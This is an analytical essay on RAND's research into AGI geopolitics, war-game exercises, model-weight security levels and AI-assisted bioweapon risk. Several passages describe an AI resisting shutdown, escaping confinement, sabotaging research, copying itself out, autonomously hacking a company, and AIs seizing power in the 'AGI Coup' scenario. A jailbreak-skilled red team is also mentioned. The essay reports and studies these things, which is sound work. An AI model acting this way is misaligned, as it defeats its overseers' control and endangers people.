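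"Systemic shifts" in national power would come more slowly, as armed forces adopted AGI at scale. Mitre listed some old military contests that AGI might tilt: hiding against finding, precision against numbers, and central against dispersed command. If AI made submarines easy to find, for example, a country that relied on hiding them would lose much of its strength even if no one invented a new weapon. Mitre drew on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than discovering it first.

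The third problem, "empowered nonexperts", concerns people who want to build dangerous weapons but lack the training. AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context. Mitre used malware as his example when speaking to a cybersecurity panel. He conceded that building a weapon of mass destruction takes more than knowing how, but thought that related technologies were making the practical work easier and that AI agents might do some of it themselves.

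Under "artificial entities", Mitre considered an AGI with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor in world affairs. It might use its programming skill to escape the system its developers confined it to and operate across the internet. It might also be misaligned and cause harm that nobody intended. In the extreme case, it would resist being turned off because that would stop it from achieving its goals.

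The last problem, "instability", could arise before anyone has built AGI. Countries and companies racing to build it might frighten one another into an arms build-up or a pre-emptive attack, as many people feared during the Cold War. Mitre argued that beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, since a government will act on what it thinks its rival can do.

### How progress on one problem can worsen another

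Mitre told SMA's audience that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. Wonder weapons and instability are two problems that could conflict in this way. If the president believes that the first country with AGI could disable its rivals' defences, the obvious response is to hurry. The government could put public money into American companies, relax energy rules, give developers classified data and keep advanced chips out of China. If this works, China is less likely to get the weapon first.

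Chinese officials would see much of this, but they could not see how close the American companies were. If they also believed the weapon was possible, they would have to consider that China might soon be unable to retaliate and that waiting would weaken its position. They might rush their own programme with less testing, or use force while they still could. This could happen even if the weapon turned out to be impossible. The United States could calm the rivalry by slowing down, but if China carried on, the original danger would return and China would be more likely than the United States to get the weapon.

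How much risk a country should take to develop AGI first depends on the size and duration of the advantage it would gain. Mitre's account of wonder weapons implies that being first could be decisive, but his account of systemic shifts implies that being first matters less than adopting the technology well. If Horowitz's history is the better guide, a lead of a few months would bring little benefit and would not justify increasing the risk of war. Mitre's testimony does not rank the problems or offer a rule for choosing between them.

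The problems of systemic shifts and empowered nonexperts conflict in a similar way. A country that wants to adopt AGI quickly has to give many people access to it, and some of them may misuse it.

A year later, two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposed a way out of the first conflict in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that an all-out race, driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting lead, is itself a serious danger to the United States. They would have the country make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This should leave a rival with less to gain from attacking. The Action Plan opens with a race for global dominance, which Frelinger and Mueller count among the hazards. This suggests that RAND did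 not simply adopt the new administration's priorities.

### Safety concerns recast for defence officials

Two of the five problems, empowered nonexperts and artificial entities, are familiar from earlier writing on AI safety as misuse and misalignment. Biden's order had already named both dangers, and Alstott had warned about AI-assisted weapons in 2023. When Mitre told the committee that oversees the armed forces that an AGI might resist being turned off, he was repeating a concern from the safety debate of the Biden years. He cited testimony that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave in July 2023 to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. Mitre suggested that officials use the five problems as a "rubric" to judge how well the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI.

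Mitre describes a runaway AI to this new audience as an independent actor on the world stage, which puts it in the same class as the hostile states and terrorist groups that defence officials already plan for. This may make the danger easier for them to take seriously, but it also draws attention away from the company that trained the model and from the months before release, when somebody could still have stopped it. Alstott's proposals had focused on those months.

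In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre (2025) made three recommendations. He wanted national security officials to understand the current state of the technology, because companies, not governments, are developing it. He wanted the armed forces to experiment with military uses, with enough computing power and the right networks, and to let operators try the systems themselves. He also wanted plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. The experiments would include looking for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", so the government would be seeking what he lists as the first problem. This makes sense if a rival would otherwise find such a weapon first, but it can also start an arms race.

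None of these recommendations would require a developer to report on a model, test it or withhold it. The testimony also omits unemployment, discrimination, privacy and false information, and the possibility that a government or company might use AGI against people in its own country. Some of these omissions are to be expected in a short statement to a subcommittee on military cybersecurity. Still, the remedy changed between Alstott and Mitre as well as the justification. Mitre warns of the same hazards, but he recommends preparations by the government instead of rules for companies.

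The new administration probably did not cause this. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* dates RAND's initiative on the subject to December 2023, under Biden. A paper that appeared three weeks after the revocation was almost certainly well advanced before it. Mitre also had his own reasons to write for defence planners. He had spent over a decade at the Defense Department, where he advised the deputy secretary on AI and served as executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. The timing may explain why he did not ask Congress for new regulation in March 2025, when the White House was removing regulation, but he may never have intended to.

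Later work from the same initiative gives a broader reason for acting. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) write that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a society in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build that society. Each depends on the other. The first is close to what safety researchers have long wanted, and the paper appeared more than a year into Trump's term.

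The weapons attracted the most attention at the time. The Washington Times (2025) began its report on the hearing with Mitre's warning about wonder weapons in cyberspace, though it later described an AGI that escapes control. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, had just come from a closed meeting with military agencies. He said the Pentagon "must rapidly harness the advances of AI technologies" to outpace its adversaries. Both senators who already held that view and those who worried about losing control of AI could find support in Mitre's list.

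### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put the call for contingency plans into practice. They adapt an older RAND method in which players confront a crisis and then consider how they could have prepared. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance. They think policy is more likely to develop in response to particular crises, so officials should use games to find out beforehand what information, powers and plans they would want.

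A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually take the parts of cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council, such as the secretaries of state and defence, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. The players discuss what it means, weigh options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a course to the president. The facilitator then introduces a second stage of the crisis, usually worse than the first, and the players judge their earlier advice. Note-takers record what the players disagreed about and what they wished they had.

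RAND's Rich Girven said that by October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 hours of play. That implies around 700 participants, or fewer if some people played more than once.

The first report on the games was Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), published on 14 October. Six groups played this scenario. In the first stage, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

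The players had trouble judging the technical claims behind the Chinese deadline and the American company's announcement, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They also wanted an established way for officials to work with AI companies before a crisis. To help American developers, they often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation, and discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or classified data.

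Players disagreed most about what to do next, and they divided along the conflict between two of the problems, wonder weapons and instability. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese AI or speed up American AI. Players who put safety first would accept a smaller lead over China in return for an understanding with it. The definition of AGI also mattered, because it affected how much time players thought they had left to act.

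Six sessions cannot show which players were right. The scenario's designers chose the Chinese budget and the deadline, so the result is not evidence that such a programme is likely. The more useful finding is that players who received the same briefing gave opposite advice because they held different beliefs about first-mover advantage. Better evidence about first-mover advantage would help the government more than further argument about whether to be tough on China.

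Smith and colleagues found a similar conflict in the Robot Insurgency scenario, which four groups played over two months beginning in spring 2025. It opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States should then pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had carried out the attack, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The government could hardly do both at once. In the second stage, players learned that a swarm of uncontrolled AI agents was responsible, and every group wanted to work with China against them.

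Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places in those four sessions, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. Smith and colleagues say the officials included serving political appointees, who in spring 2025 would have been Trump's. These appointees spent an afternoon planning for a loss of control over AI while the White House was rewriting AI policy around dominance. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long supported work on AI risk, helped fund the research.

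The exercises have continued and have covered more than competition with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. The crisis also involved empowered nonexperts, as groups outside any government raced to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

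### Eight ways AGI could change the balance of power

In July 2025, RAND also published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study of where AGI might leave the United States in the long run. The study defines AGI strictly, as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted several futures, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They chose futures for how much they would matter rather than how likely they were.

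The eight scenarios combine two questions: how many developers control AGI, and which countries gain power from it.

| Who gains power | Several developers | One developer or country far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: America and its allies adopt AGI fastest and limit rivals' access to chips | *The New '90s*: American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government, and rivals trail by more than a year |
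| US adversaries | *Cold War 2*: America loses its clear edge, and China matches it | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits centralised states, and China gains influence while America struggles with unemployment and unrest |
| Neither side | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and states cannot control who uses it | *The AGI Coup*: AGIs work together, escape human control and become the dominant power |
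| Nobody, because development stops or slows | *The Corked Bottle*: after an AI accident, a treaty restricts AGI, but America and China both evade it | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling behind for good and turns to force |

In both scenarios that favour the United States, American developers lead and the rest of the country puts AGI to use quickly. Washington keeps advanced chips from its adversaries, society copes with the disruption, and the developers make AGI reliable enough to do what people want.

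Most of the bad outcomes follow when one of these conditions fails. In *Cold War 2*, China gets enough chips and expertise to build an equivalent AGI. In *The Wild Frontier*, chips are easy to obtain and models spread freely, so an early American lead gives little advantage. In *Authoritarian Advantage*, the United States fails to cope with automation and disinformation at home. In *The AGI Coup*, companies hurry, their safeguards are too weak, and the systems pursue goals of their own. Safety remains essential even in a study organised around national power, because an American lead doesn't help if the United States cannot control the systems it has built.

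*Mushroom Cloud Computing* is an exception to this pattern, because the United States succeeds in keeping chips from China and that success provokes the crisis. In *The New '90s*, the same policy helps produce American dominance. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when American sanctions helped persuade Japan's leaders to attack before their country grew weaker. They note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. Whether chip controls lead to the best or worst result may therefore depend on how China's leaders respond, which Washington can only influence.

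The scenarios cannot prove that any policy works, because the authors chose the outcomes first and then asked what would have to be true for each to happen. They admit that they do not know whether leading in AI would bring a lasting geopolitical advantage or whether a country could do just as well by following closely behind. They also interviewed mainly AI experts, who may have overrated the importance of technical questions.

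The researchers first showed their interviewees a different set of futures. In one, strict controls on AGI led to a scientific renaissance. Another was an early version of *The Corked Bottle*, and in the rest, governance failed in different ways. Those futures depended on whether the world governed AGI well, while the ones in the published table depend on who gains power. The published version is closer to the Trump administration's thinking, but RAND's interest in national power is older. In *AI and Geopolitics*, published four days after Biden signed his order, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) asked how AI might affect the rise and fall of nations.

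The researchers' advice changed more than the question they were asking. In 2023 they wrote that governments would need "new regulatory frameworks" whether or not AI threatened humanity's existence. In 2025 they made no detailed recommendations, but the first implication they drew for policymakers was to invest in American leadership. Alliances came next, followed by safety and alignment protocols, which they thought might be necessary on any path.

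### Planning for a technology that may not arrive

Smith and colleagues called AGI hypothetical, and Pavel and colleagues assumed that it was possible and would transform the world. One objection to planning on this assumption is that officials who spend years rehearsing for AGI may come to expect it, and may take risks to get it first.

An article in The Dispatch (2025), which the Center for a New American Security republished, urged humility because "no one knows whether AGI is possible". In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, the former secretary of the Navy called it a strategic error to rely on a future "messianic" AGI instead of the "spiky" breakthroughs of the present. Current AI is spiky, meaning that it is far better at some tasks than at others. A model that is poor at general reasoning might still change cyberwarfare, and an official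 waiting for AGI could miss that change.

Mitre and Predd write in their abstract that the pace of progress towards AGI is "shrouded in a cloud of uncertainty", and they see that uncertainty as a reason to plan. They treat AGI as "a technically credible possibility" and argue that if the government assumes the opposite and is wrong, it will have no ideas ready when AGI arrives. Chorev and Predd (2025) make the same case from history in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's plans, although officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind them. Chorev and Predd say leaders should be ready to adapt, whether they are bullish or bearish about AI.

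This is a good argument for contingency plans, which cost little if AGI never comes, but a much weaker one for expensive or dangerous policies that make sense only if AGI is near and the first country to build it gains a decisive advantage. Mitre and Predd's reply also largely fails to answer Danzig's complaint, which was about how officials should divide their attention. Mitre's recommendations do reduce the competition for that attention, since officials can study and experiment with the models they already have.

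The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026 partly supported both sides. Officials were worried about its hacking capabilities, which were close to Mitre's example of a wonder weapon. But they did not have to decide whether Mythos was AGI before acting, and a plan that required them to decide first would have come too late.

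## Protecting AI model weights from theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's permission, monitoring or safeguards. Alstott pressed for legal protection of weights in 2023, and RAND continued to work on weight security after Trump revoked Biden's order. This work needed less adjustment than most of RAND's AI research, because many of the defences that keep out criminal gangs also help against foreign intelligence services.

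### Why thieves would want the weights

Alstott and five co-authors wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published in the last year of Biden's presidency. The lead author was Sella Nevo, an information security specialist who had run a flood-forecasting team at Google and now directs CAST. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The people they thanked included Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher.

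RAND concentrated on weights because a trained model combines everything that is hard to get: computing power, data and skill in designing algorithms. It cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that expense, and running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need the architecture, the model's structure before training, but companies find that harder to keep secret, and an expert might work it out from the weights.

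Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Most employees can use a model without being able to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it. Theft was already a real danger in 2024. RAND cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral as evidence of one certain leak, and arguably a second, of a model among the most capable of its time.

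### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | Access controls and ordinary commercial security products |
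| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
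| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first level to include insiders among the attackers, and RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a company that had reached only SL2. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their class of attacker, but the definition of SL5 is more cautious and requires only that somebody could plausibly make that claim. RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

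The experts largely agreed about the first two security levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also said the number of employees with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. The measures listed for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

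RAND offered the levels as a common vocabulary, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. It left the most contentious question, which models need which level, for companies or governments to decide based on each model's capabilities.

### The Action Plan and openly released weights

The Action Plan's standard for military and intelligence data centres almost exactly matches RAND's SL5, but the plan offers private developers only help. Officials may have taken the standard from RAND or from the security specialists RAND had interviewed. Either way, RAND researchers who wanted weights to be better protected could make the case to the new administration without changing their recommendation.

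The plan also encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that foreign businesses and researchers will build on whichever open models are best, so the United States gains influence if those models are American. Developers still decide whether to publish. A government can guard some weights and welcome the release of others without contradiction if the released models are weaker or harmless. The two goals conflict when a developer wants to publish one of the most capable models in the world, because a foreign spy would no longer need to steal it and a terrorist could remove its safeguards.

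RAND addressed open models in a few lines in 2024. It said the levels do not apply to them, because guarding particular copies of a model that is already public has no value. It also said the decision to publish future models should depend on "whether their risks justify controlling access to them". That test would sometimes count against publication, a possibility the plan does not address. But RAND did not say how much risk would be too much, and it described assessing such risks as a young field.

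Good security may also only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models what happens after a developer demonstrates a frontier capability. Hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so the capability becomes cheaper to reproduce and more actors find it worth having. Others can therefore catch up even if the developer's model weights are never stolen. The delay is useful if defenders use it to prepare, for example by repairing software flaws before criminals have a model that can find them.

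### Four ways to make companies comply

High security is expensive and slows researchers down, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its competitors. In October 2025, three months after the Action Plan, RAND published a study of how to change this incentive, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). It examined seven American regimes that enforce security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. These regimes worked less well when they lacked a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to check compliance or a way to enforce it. The study then outlined four governance approaches for AI.

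| Approach | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What happens on failure | Security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | The government, with audits, inspections and its own penetration tests | Penalties, public disclosure, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The government, for developers that want to sell to it | An outside assessor | Suspension or loss of the authorisation | Medium |
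| Industry certification | An industry-led body, possibly a consortium | An outside auditor, then a committee of the body | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company, drawing on any jointly developed standards | Nobody with formal authority | No formal penalty | Low |

The last column gives the researchers' own ratings. They ranked the designs in the same order for likelihood of compliance, and in roughly the reverse order for burden on companies. Government enforcement places the greatest burden on the industry, while certification and self-regulation place little. These ratings are judgements informed by experience in other industries, but nobody has tried the designs on AI developers.

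Mitch and colleagues did not recommend one approach. They wrote that a policymaker who thinks AI might eventually cause "catastrophic societal harms" may have reason to choose government enforcement, and that one who is less worried may prefer a lighter approach. This is a fair account of the disagreement, but it also meant that RAND did not have to tell the Trump administration to regulate.

The strictest approach goes further than the conclusion. Congress would create an "AI Safety and Security Institute", restoring the word "Safety", which Lutnick had removed from the name of the government's testing body in June. Developers would register their models and file quarterly risk reports, much as they would have done under the Commerce Department's abandoned rule. RAND therefore still presented compulsory reporting as an option in late 2025, though as part of a security regime and in only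 one of four approaches.

The weakest approach on the list, and the closest to the administration's policy, is for the government to share intelligence with developers, work with them on standards, and give them access to its penetration testing and staff vetting. Trump's June 2026 national security memorandum offers several of these to willing companies. Mitch and colleagues thought such help would improve security only in particular areas and only at the companies that chose to take part.

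### What companies have done with the levels

RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with Nevo published on 23 July, states in its introduction that his work on weights set a standard "now used in many frontier AI labs". This is RAND's assessment of its own work. Companies can use the levels to describe their security without reaching the higher ones, and Nevo has criticised how little some have promised.

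After CAISI was created in June 2025, Nevo wrote *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. He pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 (SL2) for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By RAND's definitions, SL2 does not stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee. Nevo also wrote that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

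Nevo gave two reasons why competition would not fix this. First, a company suffers only part of the damage when someone compromises its model. If a foreign state hides a flaw in a model to exploit in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits are unaffected. Second, a company that spends heavily on security before its competitors do is at a disadvantage.

Security staff from several developers have nonetheless helped work out what SL5 would involve by joining the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to let American AI companies adopt SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The Institute expects that, on the present course, AI will be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

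*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft, published in March. It credits RAND with the term "SL5" and defines the attacker more concretely, as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, because companies cannot add them in an emergency. The weights would be kept in enclosures inside a network with no outside connections, and physical limits on data flow would stop anyone from sending out a whole model.

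This would burden developers. Each enclosure has to occupy a single site, and developers have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several distant data centres might become impossible. They also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The contributors they thank include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though they note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft.

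The draft extends RAND's idea to misaligned models, which might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat. They expect many of the defences against foreign states to work against it too, but the first draft contains none designed specifically for it.

Companies do not publish the level they have reached, so there is little evidence of how secure they actually are. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, one of the task force's leaders estimated that most frontier developers had nearly completed SL2 and were moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, put them at roughly SL3. If both estimates are right, developers improved over that year but were still vulnerable to capable states.

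The newsletter also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, because the company can cut off the access. But contractor access is a known route for breaches, and RAND's SL3 measures include holding suppliers to the same security standards as the company.

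RAND's security levels have also come up in government standards work. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop on AI data centres (NIST, 2026) lists a RAND talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard", alongside talks on the task force's draft and on a CAISI framework for data centre security. Two years earlier, RAND had declined to call its levels a standard. Also in July 2026, NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) set out threats, gaps and basic recommendations.

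### Data centres that could resist a state

Nevo's proposal for IFP goes well beyond standards. He wanted the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year national programme involving the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre was feasible, then build small pilots, then spend tens of billions of dollars on full-scale sites. It would own the sites and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them.

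Nevo called the aim "optionality". The government would pay to develop the tools now and decide later whether to require, reward or permit their use. This avoids a fight over regulation and, he argued, does not in itself slow AI development. The weakness is that a company can decline to use the tools when they are needed, which is when the competitive pressure he described would be strongest.

RAND's researchers then turned to engineering. Comer and Young (2026), in *Applying STPA*, used a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering to plan the defence of an AI data centre against a hostile state. The method starts from the losses an organisation must avoid and works back to the controls that would prevent them. When asked in the July 2026 interview for an especially important recent study, Nevo said RAND had advised the US government and frontier developers on building data centres that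 would withstand attacks by even the most capable states.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a design for SL5 data centres for inference, which means running an already trained model. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and joins them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods, a kind of mathematical proof, to check that the most critical components behave as specified. RAND says that stakeholders could build such centres now with proven technology.

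In 2024 RAND had said that nobody could reach SL5. This is compatible with its newer claim because the 2024 judgement concerned systems connected to the internet and defended with ready-made products. The new design is much less convenient, with fixed software, few connections and almost no one allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for most other uses. The design also leaves training unprotected, so a thief could still try to steal a new model before it reached the secure building. RAND's next step would be detailed design and prototypes, so the claim rests on engineering arguments and the design has not yet been tested by a real attack.

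Other organisations want the government to take a similar step. In 2026, IFP recommended that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres, some of which RAND manages, agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. RAND could therefore help write the guidelines as well as do the research behind them.

### Secrets that fit in a researcher's head

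Even perfect security for a model's weights would not stop a rival from learning how to build a better model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five security levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It cites evidence that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, efficiency nearly triples each year, so a stolen technique could save a rival a lot of time and hardware.

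Such techniques are much harder to protect than weights. They appear in code, documents and messages, and a researcher can give one away in conversation at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the lower levels this is ordinary good practice. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, put them in shielded rooms and vet them to government standards.

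Those restrictions could slow the company's own research and might keep outsiders from learning about safety problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict between security and productivity is probably sharper for techniques than for weights. They do not say which techniques warrant the restrictions. A company may reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its techniques only at SL2.

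### When AI does the hacking

RAND defined its security levels by the attackers they should stop, so a company's level can fall while its defences stay the same. If a criminal group can use an AI model to do what only an intelligence agency could do before, defences that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it. RAND's 2024 estimates of what each class of attacker could do applied only to the time of writing, and Nevo warned in a later proposal that AI would increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources.

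RAND now says CAST's tasks include assessing and planning for AI's cybersecurity capabilities. In the July 2026 interview, Nevo called cyberattack "the most imminent risk, even if it's not the worst-case scenario". He expected AI to favour attackers in the near term because defenders need time to catch up. As his earlier proposal explains, an attacker can try a new tool at once, while a defender has to evaluate it, get approval and install it across critical systems.

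Nevo thought that models able to carry out an entire attack on a business network, even when directed by someone unskilled, might spread within a year. He said that a frontier model had hacked an outside company on its own that same week to achieve its goals. He also said that if criminals around the world got such models, the present limits on cybercrime would disappear.

Theft is more dangerous when the stolen model can hack, because the thief can use it as a weapon and to steal the next model. This also makes it easier to argue for securing weights under any administration, since a criminal with such a model threatens both companies and government networks.

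### Dangerous tools and national assets

RAND's main public argument in 2024 for preventing theft of model weights was that stolen models could be misused. The full title of its weights report ends with *Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models*, and RAND wrote that a model might need protection because "its capabilities pose a risk to public safety". RAND also described weights as a company's asset, calling them "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work". It connected national security to the dangers of future models and to "the security and interests of the broader public". The report's introduction does not mention a US lead over China.

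Nevo's proposal for IFP treated model weights as national assets. The programme was meant "to secure America's strategic AI assets from theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". The proposal began with AI's growing importance to the economy, defence and software. It also covered more threats than the 2024 study, which examined only the copying of weights and set tampering aside as important but outside its scope. Once the armed forces and much of the economy depend on a model, an enemy may do more harm by corrupting it than by copying it.

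RAND researchers also continued to give the older reason for protecting weights, that theft could spread dangerous capabilities. Nevo's complaint about Google DeepMind in the same proposal was about mass casualties. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave both reasons, writing that theft could "compress years of AI progress for adversaries" and that some techniques might "lower barriers to dangerous capabilities". In August 2026, Sytsma wrote about keeping "dangerous AI capabilities away from untrustworthy actors", which could include actors other than rival states.

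RAND partly reframed its case for protecting model weights after January 2025, placing more emphasis on AI as a national asset. The new administration is a likely reason, since Nevo was asking it for tens of billions of dollars. But AI had also become more valuable to the country, and Biden's officials would have understood the argument too.

The reason for preventing theft affects which models the government should protect first. If the concern is losing a national asset, it should start with the most valuable models, but if the concern is misuse, it should start with the most dangerous ones, which may be different. For example, a small, cheap model trained on biological data could help someone make a pathogen yet be of little value in competition with China.

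## AI and biological weapons

Biden's order and Trump's Action Plan both count biological weapons among the dangers of frontier AI, but what RAND's researchers said about that danger changed. In January 2024, a RAND team reported that chatbots made no measurable difference to people planning a biological attack. In 2025, a RAND paper argued that AI models already on the market increased the risk, and by July 2026 Nevo was warning that models were getting closer to making pathogens by themselves.

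### The 2024 red-team study

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would help attackers more than the internet already does. Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers across four scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies, and a private military company preparing the way for a conventional war. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two LLMs from the summer of 2023, labelled A and B.

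Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan of attack. Four biologists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and met for two days to debate their scores before settling them. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. This is sensible because an attack fails if either its biology or its operations fail. A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

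The internet-only teams scored 3.52 on average, the teams with model A 3.64 and the teams with model B 2.96. Overall, the teams with an LLM did slightly worse than those without, by 0.22 points. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. None of the plans was good enough for a real attacker to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

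Judging from the chat logs, the companies' safeguards seem to explain part of this result. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Model B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. A refusal does not show what a model could have answered, so a model without safeguards might have been more useful than Model A.

Mouton and colleagues ran three extra teams. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. The third team was expert at bypassing a model's safeguards and had the best plan. But its biology score came mainly from its members' careful reading of academic papers. Only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

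A team's membership therefore seemed to matter more than its access to an LLM. Large differences between teams can hide a modest effect, which is a serious weakness in an experiment with eight LLM-assisted plans and four others. A calculation from the published averages and test statistics shows that the results are compatible with LLMs improving a plan by about 0.8 points or worsening it by about 1.2. An improvement of 0.8 on a baseline of 3.5 would be large enough to matter.

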